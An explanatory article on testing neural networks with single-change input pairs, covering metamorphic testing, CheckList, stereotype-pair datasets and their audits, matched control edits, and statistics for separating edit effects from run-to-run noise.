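# Testing neural networks by changing one input at a time

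## What a single-change test is

In a single-change test, the tester gives a neural network two inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers and language models because both can answer correctly and then go wrong after an edit that a person would hardly notice.

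A model might be asked, "The museum is open from 9:00 to 17:00. Can Maria go in at 16:00?" The right answer is yes. Changing only "Maria" to "Helen" doesn't affect the right answer, but changing only "16:00" to "18:00" makes it no. A model that handles the question properly should give the same answer after the name change and a different answer after the time change.

The original question is the *base input*. A *factor is* anything about it that a tester can vary, such as the visitor's name or the hour of the visit. A *single-change pair*, or *minimal pair*, is a base input and a copy that differs from it in one factor. A pair is *answer-preserving* if both inputs have the same right answer, as in the Maria–Helen pair, and *answer-changing* if their right answers differ, as in the pair with two different hours. A *suite* is a fixed collection of pairs with a rule for scoring them. Testers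 seldom write every edit by hand, so they use *operators*, procedures that each make one kind of change, such as inserting a typo or blurring an image.

A *flip* is a change in the model's answer, or in whether that answer is correct, between the two inputs of a pair. If the answer changes from yes to no when Maria becomes Helen, the model has failed, but the same change is correct when 16:00 becomes 18:00. A model that answers yes at both times has kept its answer but gone from right to wrong. *Pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gets both inputs right, avoids this ambiguity. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The *noise floor* is the rate of flips on identical input, and a tester can learn something about an edit from flips only if the edit produces more of them than repeating the same input does.

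### What an average score leaves out

Testers usually grade a model by the share of test questions it answers correctly. This score doesn't show whether the model would still be right after an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and a tester then makes one such edit to every question. One model may keep all 80 right answers while the other loses all 80.

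Scoring the edited questions as well helps only partly, because the two scores do not show whether a model got the same questions right in both versions. Suppose both models also get 80 of the 100 edited questions right. One model may get the same 80 right as before, which makes its pair accuracy 80%. The other may gain the 20 questions it used to miss and lost 20 it used to get right, so that it answers only 60 correctly in both versions and its correctness flips on 40. In general, if a model has accuracy *a* on both the base inputs and the edited ones, its pair accuracy can lie anywhere between 2*a* − 1 (or zero, where *a* is below one half) and *a*. That range is 20 points wide at 80% accuracy and 5 points wide at 95%, so a high score on both sets limits how much fragility can go undetected, while a high score on the base inputs alone does not.

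Published robustness figures are often averages of this sort. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing image and text classifiers, defines robustness as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly after a given perturbation, meaning an edit that should not change the right answer. This share is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on blurred pictures, for example, but it does not show whether the model gets the same pictures right before and after blurring.

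### Why a suite needs both kinds of pair

The museum question gives four pairs, two of each kind. The table below shows how two deliberately bad models score on them. One always answers yes. The other answers yes to the exact wording of the base question and no to any other text, as a model might if it had memorised that question.

| Edit to the base question | Right answers (base, edited) | Model that always answers yes | Model that answers yes only to the base wording |
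|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria" becomes "Helen" | yes, yes | yes, yes: pass | yes, no: fail |
| "museum" becomes "library" | yes, yes | yes, yes: pass | yes, no: fail |
| Visit at 16:00 becomes 18:00 | yes, no | yes, yes: fail | yes, no: pass |
| Closing time 17:00 becomes 15:00 | yes, no | yes, yes: fail | yes, no: pass |

The model that always answers yes passes every answer-preserving pair, however many there are, and fails every answer-changing pair. The memorising model does the reverse. Both models get three of the five distinct questions right and have a pair accuracy of 50%, so a tester who pools the two kinds of pair into one number cannot tell the models apart. The tester has to report the results for each kind separately.

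Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to make a model err, makes the same distinction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes excessive sensitivity (the answer changes when it should not) and excessive invariance (the answer stays the same when it should change) as complementary failures. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues use the constant classifier as their extreme case, calling it "trivially perturbation-robust" but pointing out that it fails whenever an edit changes the right answer.

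Nobody would deploy a constant classifier, so Jacobsen and colleagues also construct one that is almost perfect on ordinary test data but still fails in both ways. The inputs are points in a 500-dimensional space, each lying on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on, which the correct method does by measuring the point's distance from the centre. The flawed classifier computes that distance from only 490 of the 500 coordinates. Its accuracy on a finite set of test points is still nearly 100%, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance.

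If a point on the outer sphere slides along the surface so that more of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates, the right answer remains "outer", but the distance that the classifier computes shrinks until its answer flips to "inner". This is a failure on an answer-preserving pair. If a point on the inner sphere gains length in the missing coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, the right answer changes to "outer", but the computed distance stays the same and the classifier still outputs "inner". This is a failure on an answer-changing pair. Inner points never fail the answer-preserving test, because sliding them along their sphere cannot raise the computed distance above 1. A tester who drew base inputs only from the inner sphere and made only answer-preserving edits would therefore find nothing wrong with this classifier.

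The same researchers tested real image models for excessive invariance, using handwritten digits. They edited images towards a different digit while staying within the limits the field used for "small" perturbations. Human judges agreed that the digit had changed in 55% of cases when the limit was on how many pixels could change, and in 21% when it was on how far any one pixel could change. On those successful edits, models trained to hold their answers steady matched the human label less than 58% and less than 5% of the time respectively, and did worse than models without such training. The experiment shows that training against excessive sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse, but it dates from 2019 and used small pictures of digits, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is in current systems.

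### What counts as one change

Whether an edit counts as one change depends on the unit the tester uses. A language model receives text as tokens, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and a single word may be one token or several. Replacing a common name with a rare one changes one word but perhaps three tokens, and it shifts the position of every later token. A name can also suggest a person's sex, ethnic origin, religion, age and class all at once. If a model's advice flips when the name changes, the tester has found an effect of the name but still does not know which of those signals produced it.

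Images raise the same difficulty, because a blur is one operation with one setting but can alter every pixel. Arif and colleagues observe that standard test collections treat blur and fog as single changes, although simulated fog combines several visual effects. A failure under fog is therefore harder to trace to a cause than a failure under a change of brightness.

The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the right answer changes. In the digit experiment, the edits that limited the number of changed pixels altered about 26 of the 784 on average, and more than half of them turned the picture into a different digit for human viewers. A heavy blur can alter all 784 pixels and leave the digit legible. The tester has to choose and state the unit of change, then judge separately whether the right answer has changed.

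### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long had to decide whether a change in sound changes meaning. They use minimal pairs to find out which differences in sound a language uses to tell words apart. "Pin" and "bin" differ in one consonant and mean different things, so English treats the two consonants as distinct. An English speaker can say "man" with a rising or a falling pitch without changing the word, but in Chinese a syllable with that sound can mean "deceive" with a rising pitch and "slow" with a falling one. A recording of the sounds can't show whether the pitch changes the meaning, so the linguist needs someone who understands the words. In the same way, whoever builds a test suite for a neural network has to establish the right answers from outside the network.

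Software engineers faced the opposite problem and turned to paired tests because they had no right answer to check against. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking its output by hand is impractical. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. The tester runs the program again with the points swapped, and if the distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the true distance is still unknown. Metamorphic testing is the general method of checking a relation that must hold between the outputs of related inputs.

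The relation need not be equality. In another of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but a bug makes it skip an entry each time it moves to the upper half. Asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. It should therefore find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but it finds neither. A tester who had stopped at the correct output would have missed the fault. The method can also miss faults, because two route lengths can agree and both be wrong. A relation that holds is therefore weaker evidence than a pair of answers checked against a key.

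The approach suits language models because much of what people ask them to do has no answer key. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical relation: replacing a word with a synonym should not change the sentiment, such as positive or negative, that the model assigns to a text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models with 36 such relations. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that implements 36 of the 191 relations its developers had collected, but still describes metamorphic testing of language models as underexplored.

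The third source is the experiment that varies one factor at a time. The 1852 plan for the Broadbalk wheat field at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, gave one plot nitrogen and phosphate and another nitrogen, phosphate and potash. The difference between the two harvests measured the effect of potash. The method's main limitation, that one factor's effect may depend on the others, was published decades before anyone could apply the method to a neural network. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, a paper on the design of field trials, gives an example. One experimenter measures the response to fertiliser on what seems the best variety of a crop. Three years later a colleague announces that another variety is better, and nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, had already rejected as "wholly mistaken" the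 maxim that one must "ask Nature few questions, or, ideally, one question, at a time".

Yates illustrates the point with the total yields of peas from a trial of nitrogen and potash:

| | No potash | Potash |
|---|---|---|
| No nitrogen | 317.3 | 307.5 |
| Nitrogen | 365.1 | 327.1 |

Nitrogen alone raised the yield by 47.8, and potash alone lowered it by 9.8. If the two effects had added up, both fertilisers together would have raised the yield by 38.0, to 355.3. The actual yield was 327.1, which is 28.2 lower. This −28.2 is the *interaction*, the effect of making two changes together minus the sum of their separate effects. (Yates reports half of it, −14.1, by a convention that gives all his estimates equal precision.) An experimenter who tried one fertiliser at a time would have filled in only three of the four cells and could not have worked out the fourth from them.

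For any two changes, a suite of single-change pairs tests the original input and each change alone, but not both changes together. Arif and colleagues call such tests "inherently local", giving the example of a lane-detection model for cars that might handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when both occur together. The number of untested combinations also grows quickly. Three kinds of image edit, each at six levels of severity including none, give 216 combinations, of which 15 are single changes.

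## How pairs are built and checked

Making even a single change takes care. A tester can write the second input of a pair by hand, fill slots in a template, run a program over existing inputs, or ask a generative model to edit an input. Each method offers a different kind of control and tends to produce different kinds of faulty pairs.

### Editing by hand

A person who understands the task can read the base input, decide which detail determines the answer, and change only that. Specialists build contrast sets this way, editing existing test questions so that the right answer changes. The editor can also fix words that no longer fit after the edit, such as changing "he" to "she" after changing a name. Editing by hand is slow, though, and the data reflects the editors' habits.

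*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) used crowdworkers instead of specialists to build a dataset for measuring social stereotypes in language models. Each worker wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identified the group. The name Jamal, which appeared in an example in the instructions, turned up 17 times in the finished dataset. The researchers also found 23 pairs in which the edit failed to isolate the stereotype, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters". That edit changes the group and also removes the negation, so a model's preference for one of the sentences has no clear meaning.

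### Templates

A template is a sentence with slots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models, and used templates to write many of its tests. For example, "I didn't love the food" became a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing. Ten fillers per slot would yield 1,000 sentences, and any two that differ in only one filler form a single-change pair. The fillers come from lists sorted by meaning, so the tester knows the right answers in advance.

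This control made a gender bias easy to see. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering version of BERT, an early language model, texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

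Templates produce faulty tests when a filler doesn't fit. CheckList can use a language model to suggest fillers, and for the gap in "I really ... the flight" the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". If a tester lists all four as positive verbs, the test will fail a model that correctly labels the "regret" sentence negative. A filler can also break the grammar, as when "engineer" replaces "doctor" after "a". And a thousand sentences from one template share one structure, so they give little evidence of how a model handles sentences built differently.

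### Programmed operators

An operator edits existing text or images, so a tester can apply the same edit to thousands of realistic inputs. However, the program makes the edit even when it doesn't suit the input. For example, deleting apostrophes turns "it's" into "its", which is a different word.

Whether an operator preserves the right answer also depends on the task. CheckList swaps place names in tweets about airlines, which should leave the sentiment the same. When the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, it replaces "England" with "Turkey" in only one of them, and the model should then say that they are not duplicates. A tester who reuses an operator on a new task therefore has to decide again which kind of pair it makes.

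### Edits by a generative model

A generative model can make changes that are hard to program, such as rewriting a clause or replacing an object in a photograph. Earlier systems needed a separately trained model for each type of edit, but *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2022) controls a single text generator with codes that describe the meaning of the desired sentence.

*RePair* (2026) makes training examples by editing the wrong results of search systems. When a search returns a wrong item, one model writes an instruction for changing that item as little as possible so that it matches the query. A language model or an image generator then produces several candidate edits, and the method selects one. The aim is to change only the attribute that caused the error. For images, *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires an edit to vary one feature while the conditions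 of the test still hold.

The model may change too little or too much. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) report in *iFlip* that methods which ask for an edit only once often fail to change the label as intended, and that repeated feedback gives a better balance between changing the label and keeping the text. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) measured how much text language models altered when asked for an edit that would change their own answer. On one dataset, three models succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases, but the amount of text they changed varied about fourfold, from 14 to 61 on a normalised scale, which the success rates alone would not show.

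Using a model's answers to choose which edits to keep is also risky. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) distinguishes an edit that flips a model's prediction from one that flips the true label. A flipped prediction may be a mistake, so it cannot establish the right answer for a test pair.

### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues organised their tests as a grid. The rows are capabilities that a language task may require. They suggest ten, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, robustness to typos, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The columns are three types of test:

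- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known answers. It need not contain pairs.
- An *invariance test* applies an edit that should leave the answer alone, so it consists of answer-preserving pairs.
- A *directional expectation test* applies an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet directed at an airline, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive.

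Some directional tests specify the new answer, so they work as answer-changing pairs. The airline example requires less, so even a classifier that always gives the same output would pass it.

The researchers ran the tests on commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent.

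| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with clearly positive or negative adjectives | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| "The food is not poor" and similar | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
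| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Change a location | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional expectation | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

An invariance test counted as failed only if the answer changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1, which excludes answers already close to the boundary. The near-total failures all came from minimum functionality tests. Ordinary test data had not revealed such weaknesses. A version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in its standard test set but failed 84.8% of the sentences like the one about the awful plane. These percentages apply to software from 2019 and the sentences in each test, so they can't be used to estimate how often today's systems fail.

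The list of capabilities seems to have helped testers more than the templates did. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided found an average of 2.2 faults worth fixing, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the templates found 6.2. Templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one fault on average. Each group had only six people, but the result suggests that deciding what to vary matters more than generating many variations. In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's classifier found many previously unknown faults in it, even though they had already tested it extensively.

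### What a pair has to pass

A pair is usable if its two inputs differ only in the intended factor, the right answer to each is known, and both read like something the model might receive in practice. If the edited input is garbled, the model's answer may change because of the garbling.

A program can do part of the first check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) aligns the original text with the edited one, lists every replacement, deletion and insertion, and measures what share of those changes fall on words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) records side effects of an edit, such as a change in length, lost content words, or an added or missing "not". Checking for the "not" would have caught the pair about hunters.

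Human annotators can judge whether an edit preserved the right answer and the sense of a sentence. For CrowS-Pairs, five annotators checked each pair after it was written. The researchers counted the writer as a sixth vote and kept a pair if at least three of the six considered it valid and minimally different. They calculated that a pair had a 23% chance of meeting all the criteria through random agreement. The process removed 490 of 2,000 pairs, and the researchers dropped two more for technical reasons, which left 1,508.

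Agreement statistics show how consistently annotators judge pairs, but they should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In a second check, Nangia and colleagues drew 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and 100 from StereoSet, a similar dataset, and had five people vote on each pair. The majority accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs sample and 62% of the StereoSet sample. On average, the majority included 78.4% of the voters for CrowS-Pairs and 75.4% for StereoSet. This was only moderate agreement, because a majority of five yes-or-no votes is always at least 60%, and would average about 69% if the five people voted by tossing coins. Even perfect agreement would show only that the annotators gave the same answers to the question they were asked.

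A language model can judge far more pairs than people can, but researchers first need to check its judgments. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 models' judgments with people's on whether an edit had changed the true label. The best judges were independent of the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the dataset.

### An audit of two stereotype datasets

Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs using a longer list of questions than the crowdworkers had received. They found that 3% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and at most 6% of the StereoSet examples had none of the faults on their list. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version of StereoSet, later corrected five of these types of fault by hand and counted the affected sentences. The first two examples in the table are invented, and the other three come from CrowS-Pairs.

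| Fault | Example | Sentences affected in *BanStereoSet* |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | Norwegians eat salmon | 47 |
| A stereotype about a broad group is applied to a narrower one | A belief about Arabs in general, written about Omanis | 9 |
| The two versions do not contrast a stereotype with its opposite | "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters" | 15 |
| The groups or attributes are not comparable | "Mentally ill people" replaced by "White people" | 58 |
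| The text is unnatural | "People from the Canada" | 35 |

The gap between 80% and 3% comes largely from what each group of judges had to decide. The crowdworkers judged whether a stereotype was present and which sentence expressed it more strongly. The auditors also considered whether the stereotype mattered and whether the comparison made sense, and one fault was enough to disqualify a pair. Some faults are more serious than others, so some of the 97% of CrowS-Pairs that failed the audit may still be useful. But the audit makes the published scores hard to interpret. Nangia and colleagues found that three language models preferred the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5% to 67.0% of pairs, against an ideal of 50%. Those figures don't show how much of the excess comes from faulty pairs.

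Small errors also caused trouble for later users. *COBIAS* (2024) tried to locate the differing words in each CrowS-Pairs example automatically, but typos made the results inconsistent. Researchers still kept using both datasets. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025), for example, used them to study how stereotype tests relate to one another. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) still counts the minimal-pair design of CrowS-Pairs as a major strength, which may be fair even though some individual pairs are flawed.

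### Checking the operators themselves

When a program makes the edits, a fault in one operator can spoil every pair it produces. Researchers also tend to write their own operators, so "typos" in one study may not mean the same edit as "typos" in another. Tran's *perturber* (2026) addresses both problems with a catalogue of 68 named operators in 11 families, including operators that double some of the spaces, switch to British spelling, or replace letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. Each call applies one operator. The same text, settings and random seed always give the same result, unless the operator uses a language model. Ten optional operators come from Brittlebench, another robustness study, and Tran could check his own versions against them character by character.

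Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge three times whether the edit in each of 313 pairs preserved meaning. He also measured how much of the text had changed, because approval of nearly identical texts shows little. As a negative control, he included operators that change the content, for example by adding hidden instructions. The model judged the meaning to be the same in 67% of cases for the operators meant to preserve it and in 15% for the controls. Through this check, Tran found two defects in his own operators, which he corrected but does not describe.

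On average, the judge found that only 67% of the supposedly harmless edits preserved the meaning. Changes to layout and padding scored 100%, while edits to words scored 74%. Tran attributes some low scores to the judge, which classified an added persona or a restructured data file as a new message. The judge may also have been too lenient, since it approved an edit that turned a question beginning "What is the capital of France" into one beginning "Why did the capital of France". The test used only six base texts, which was enough to reveal broken operators but too few to confirm that the others were sound.

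Tran also gives examples of flips on school science questions. When typos turned "What best describes skin?" into "Whaft best describeSS skin?", a model's answer changed from "flexible" to "brittle". Swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", barely affected average accuracy but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

### Hidden second changes and matched controls

A pair can pass all these checks and still contain a second change that a reader would miss. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment classifier treats places in Italy and West Africa differently. The base input is "The hotel in Rome was comfortable", and the edit replaces Rome with Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The new name is also longer, less common in English text, and probably split into more tokens. If the score falls, any of these differences could be the cause.

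A *matched control edit* repeats the unintended changes without the intended one. Civitavecchia, a port near Rome, also has a long, uncommon name, but it is in Italy. Accra, the capital of Ghana, allows the opposite comparison because it is in West Africa but has a short, fairly familiar name. The scores in the table are invented, and 1 means certainly positive.

| | Short, familiar name | Long, unfamiliar name |
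|---|---|---|
| Italy | Rome: 0.80 | Civitavecchia: 0.74 |
| West Africa | Accra: 0.79 | Ouagadougou: 0.73 |

Most of the 0.07 drop in the original pair comes from the form of the name, though the tester might have attributed it to the region. Changing Rome to Civitavecchia lowers the score by 0.06, and changing Civitavecchia to Ouagadougou lowers it by only another 0.01. In a real test, the tester would need to use many names in each cell and check their token counts and frequencies for the model being tested, because any two cities also differ in ways the tester hasn't matched.

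Swapping one first name for another can change more than its demographic associations, because these correlate with the name's frequency and token length. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) ran substitution experiments that varied one of these properties while controlling for the others. Both demographic associations and token length affected the models' behaviour. Earlier experiments that simply swapped names could therefore have mistaken an effect of tokenization for social bias, although An and Rudinger still found bias when they controlled for tokenization.

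Tokenization can be tested separately from other aspects of a word's form. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) examined the effects of word frequency and had to check that rare words didn't behave differently just because they had more tokens. It repeated its experiments using only words of exactly two tokens and got consistent results. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and splits it into different tokens. Finer splits generally lowered performance, but they helped on some tasks, such as counting letters. Token count cannot explain every flip. In one of Tran's examples, swapping in a confusable word changed the answer even though the question stayed at 20 tokens.

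Testers who can read a model's probabilities can also control for frequency in the scoring. Nangia and colleagues compare "John ran into his old football friend" with "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". A model may give "John" a higher probability simply because the name is more common. They therefore score only the words that the two sentences share:

score = Σ log P(shared word | all the other words in the sentence)

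The sum excludes the probability of the name itself. The name can still affect the score by changing the probabilities of the words around it. The test is meant to measure this effect, but an unfamiliar name might also make those words harder to predict.

The same problem arises when testers compare whole operators. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that editing 10% of characters changed the token sequence about six to ten times as much as editing 10% of words, across five tokenizers. A model that performs worse with typos than with missing words may therefore just have received a larger change. To address this, *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) adjusts the strength of its operators until they cause similar changes in tokenization. This measure did not apply to one operator, which replaced tokens without moving the boundaries between them, so the study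 matched that operator on the overall amount of change.

Researchers have to judge which features to match within a pair, and a poor choice can make it impossible to tell which difference caused the effect. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) used measurements taken inside language models to compare edits that changed a text's meaning with matched superficial edits. The meaning-changing edits had the larger effect, as one would expect if the models were responding to meaning. But rewrites that kept the meaning also had a strong effect, sometimes stronger than that of the meaning-changing edits, so the paper concludes that its comparison did not separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording.

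## How to tell an effect from noise

Suppose a tester runs a model on 1,000 answer-preserving pairs and sorts them by whether each answer was right:

| | Edited input right | Edited input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base input right | 760 | 40 |
| Base input wrong | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, and in 70 pairs (7%) the model gets one input right and the other wrong. The tester needs to know whether the edit made the model worse or whether chance could easily have produced these numbers.

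### Counting flips in each direction

The 930 pairs without a flip don't show which version is harder. If the edit had no net effect, each of the 70 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is too uneven for that. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.43

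If the edit had no net effect, a value at least this large would turn up about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they claim an effect, so these pairs are weak evidence that the edit lowered accuracy.

The same one-point fall would be strong evidence if it came from ten flips, all from right to wrong, because the statistic would then be 10 and the p-value about 0.002. The test therefore requires the number of flips in each direction, which can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

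An unpaired test would treat 80% and 79% as scores on two unrelated sets of questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference, would then be 1.8 points. The paired standard error is only 0.84 points, because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the saving for two models that answer the same *n* questions, and the algebra also holds for one model answering two versions of each question:

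paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × covariance / *n*

The covariance measures how closely the expected scores on the two versions rise and fall together from question to question.

A p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the edit is harmless either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.6. To claim that an edit makes no important difference, the tester should set a limit in advance for the largest tolerable change and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach and compares two samples from the same model to check that its method reports no effect where none exists.

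McNemar's test detects only a net change. If 35 answers had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero, even though the edit might have helped the model on 35 questions and hurt it on 35 others. The flips might also have happened because the model answers inconsistently, in which case the tester would have seen as many without editing anything.

### The noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the same inputs twice under the same settings and counts the flips. Some may occur even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the token with the highest score.

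Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, put 294 questions to 14 models twice, at temperature zero and with the same random seed. Correctness flipped in 221 of 4,116 cases, or 5.4%. Of these flips, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, which is not a significant difference (McNemar's statistic = 0.37). The noise varied widely between models, from no flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 (10.9%) for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also varied between tasks, with 73 flips on coding questions and one on the same number of maths questions. A tester therefore can't assume that the noise measured for one model or task applies to another. If correctness flips in 7% of cases after an edit to the input, the edit would explain little of that for a model with Lee's average noise of 5.4%, but all of it for a model that never flips on a re-run.

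Lee treats any difference in accuracy of 5.4% or less as unresolved. This rule is cautious, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an accuracy score. Claude Opus 5 flipped on 11 questions, but its total rose by only three, from 249 to 252. Across all the models, accuracy moved by about 0.2 points. Comparing flip rates with flip rates, and changes in accuracy with changes in accuracy, is more informative. Lee notes that the two rates have different denominators and that the noise estimate comes from a single pair of runs.

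The variation at temperature zero starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still affect the total.

According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of additions can differ between identical requests because a server handles several users' requests together, as a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the rounding in a tester's result. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor may finish their work in a different order each time, but the same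 matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one such processor, gave identical results to the last bit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies batch size as the largest source of variation.

These rounding differences can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then continues from different text, so a long answer may end very differently. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, a distinction *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes. Testers who run a model themselves can use software that keeps the order of addition fixed, such as the mode LMSYS offers. That can bring the noise floor to zero, but a trivial edit to the input can still change the chosen token when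 scores are nearly tied.

### Separating the edit from the noise

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, measured both kinds of flip on the same task. They showed 19 models 198 face portraits and asked whether each was a real photograph or made by AI. Before each portrait, the model saw four labelled examples. They changed the set of examples five times, keeping the instructions the same and the temperature at zero. They also repeated the original test unchanged on four of the models.

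| Model | Answers changed on identical re-run | Answers changed with new examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% | 1.2 |

Most of the two GPT models' flips also occur when the same input is re-run unchanged. Subtracting this noise leaves an effect of about 5 points for Claude and Qwen and between 2 and 3 points for the GPT models. Without the re-runs, the GPT models would have seemed much more sensitive to the examples than Claude and Qwen.

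These estimates are rough. A rate of 1.5% means three portraits out of 198 changed, so one more or one fewer would change Claude's ratio substantially. The re-run came 15 days after the original test, and the companies may have altered their models or servers in between, which would make the noise look larger than it was. Replacing the set of examples changes four pictures at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

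Subtracting the re-run rate is itself only an approximation, because an edit can change how noisy the model is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* before an edit and *q* after it, and each run is independent. The chances that two runs differ in correctness are:

- 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two runs of the base input
- 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two runs of the edited input
- *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) for one run of each

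If a model succeeds with probability *p* on the base input and *q* on the edited input, the rate at which a base run and an edited run differ in outcome exceeds the average of the two re-run rates (base against base, edited against edited) by exactly (*p* − *q*)². When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.9, the edit has clearly helped, yet a base run and an edited run differ only 42% of the time, while two base runs differ 48% of the time. A tester who re-ran only the base input would conclude that the edit did nothing. Two edited runs differ 18% of the time, so the average re-run rate is 33%. The 42% rate exceeds that average by 9 points, which equals (0.6 − 0.9)².

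With enough repeats, the tester can estimate *p* and *q* directly and compare them. Repeats also help paired comparisons detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

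Asking the same questions repeatedly can remove only the noise in the model's answers. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, which only more questions can reduce. In an example by Miller, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking it four times halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats could cut the variance by more than two thirds.

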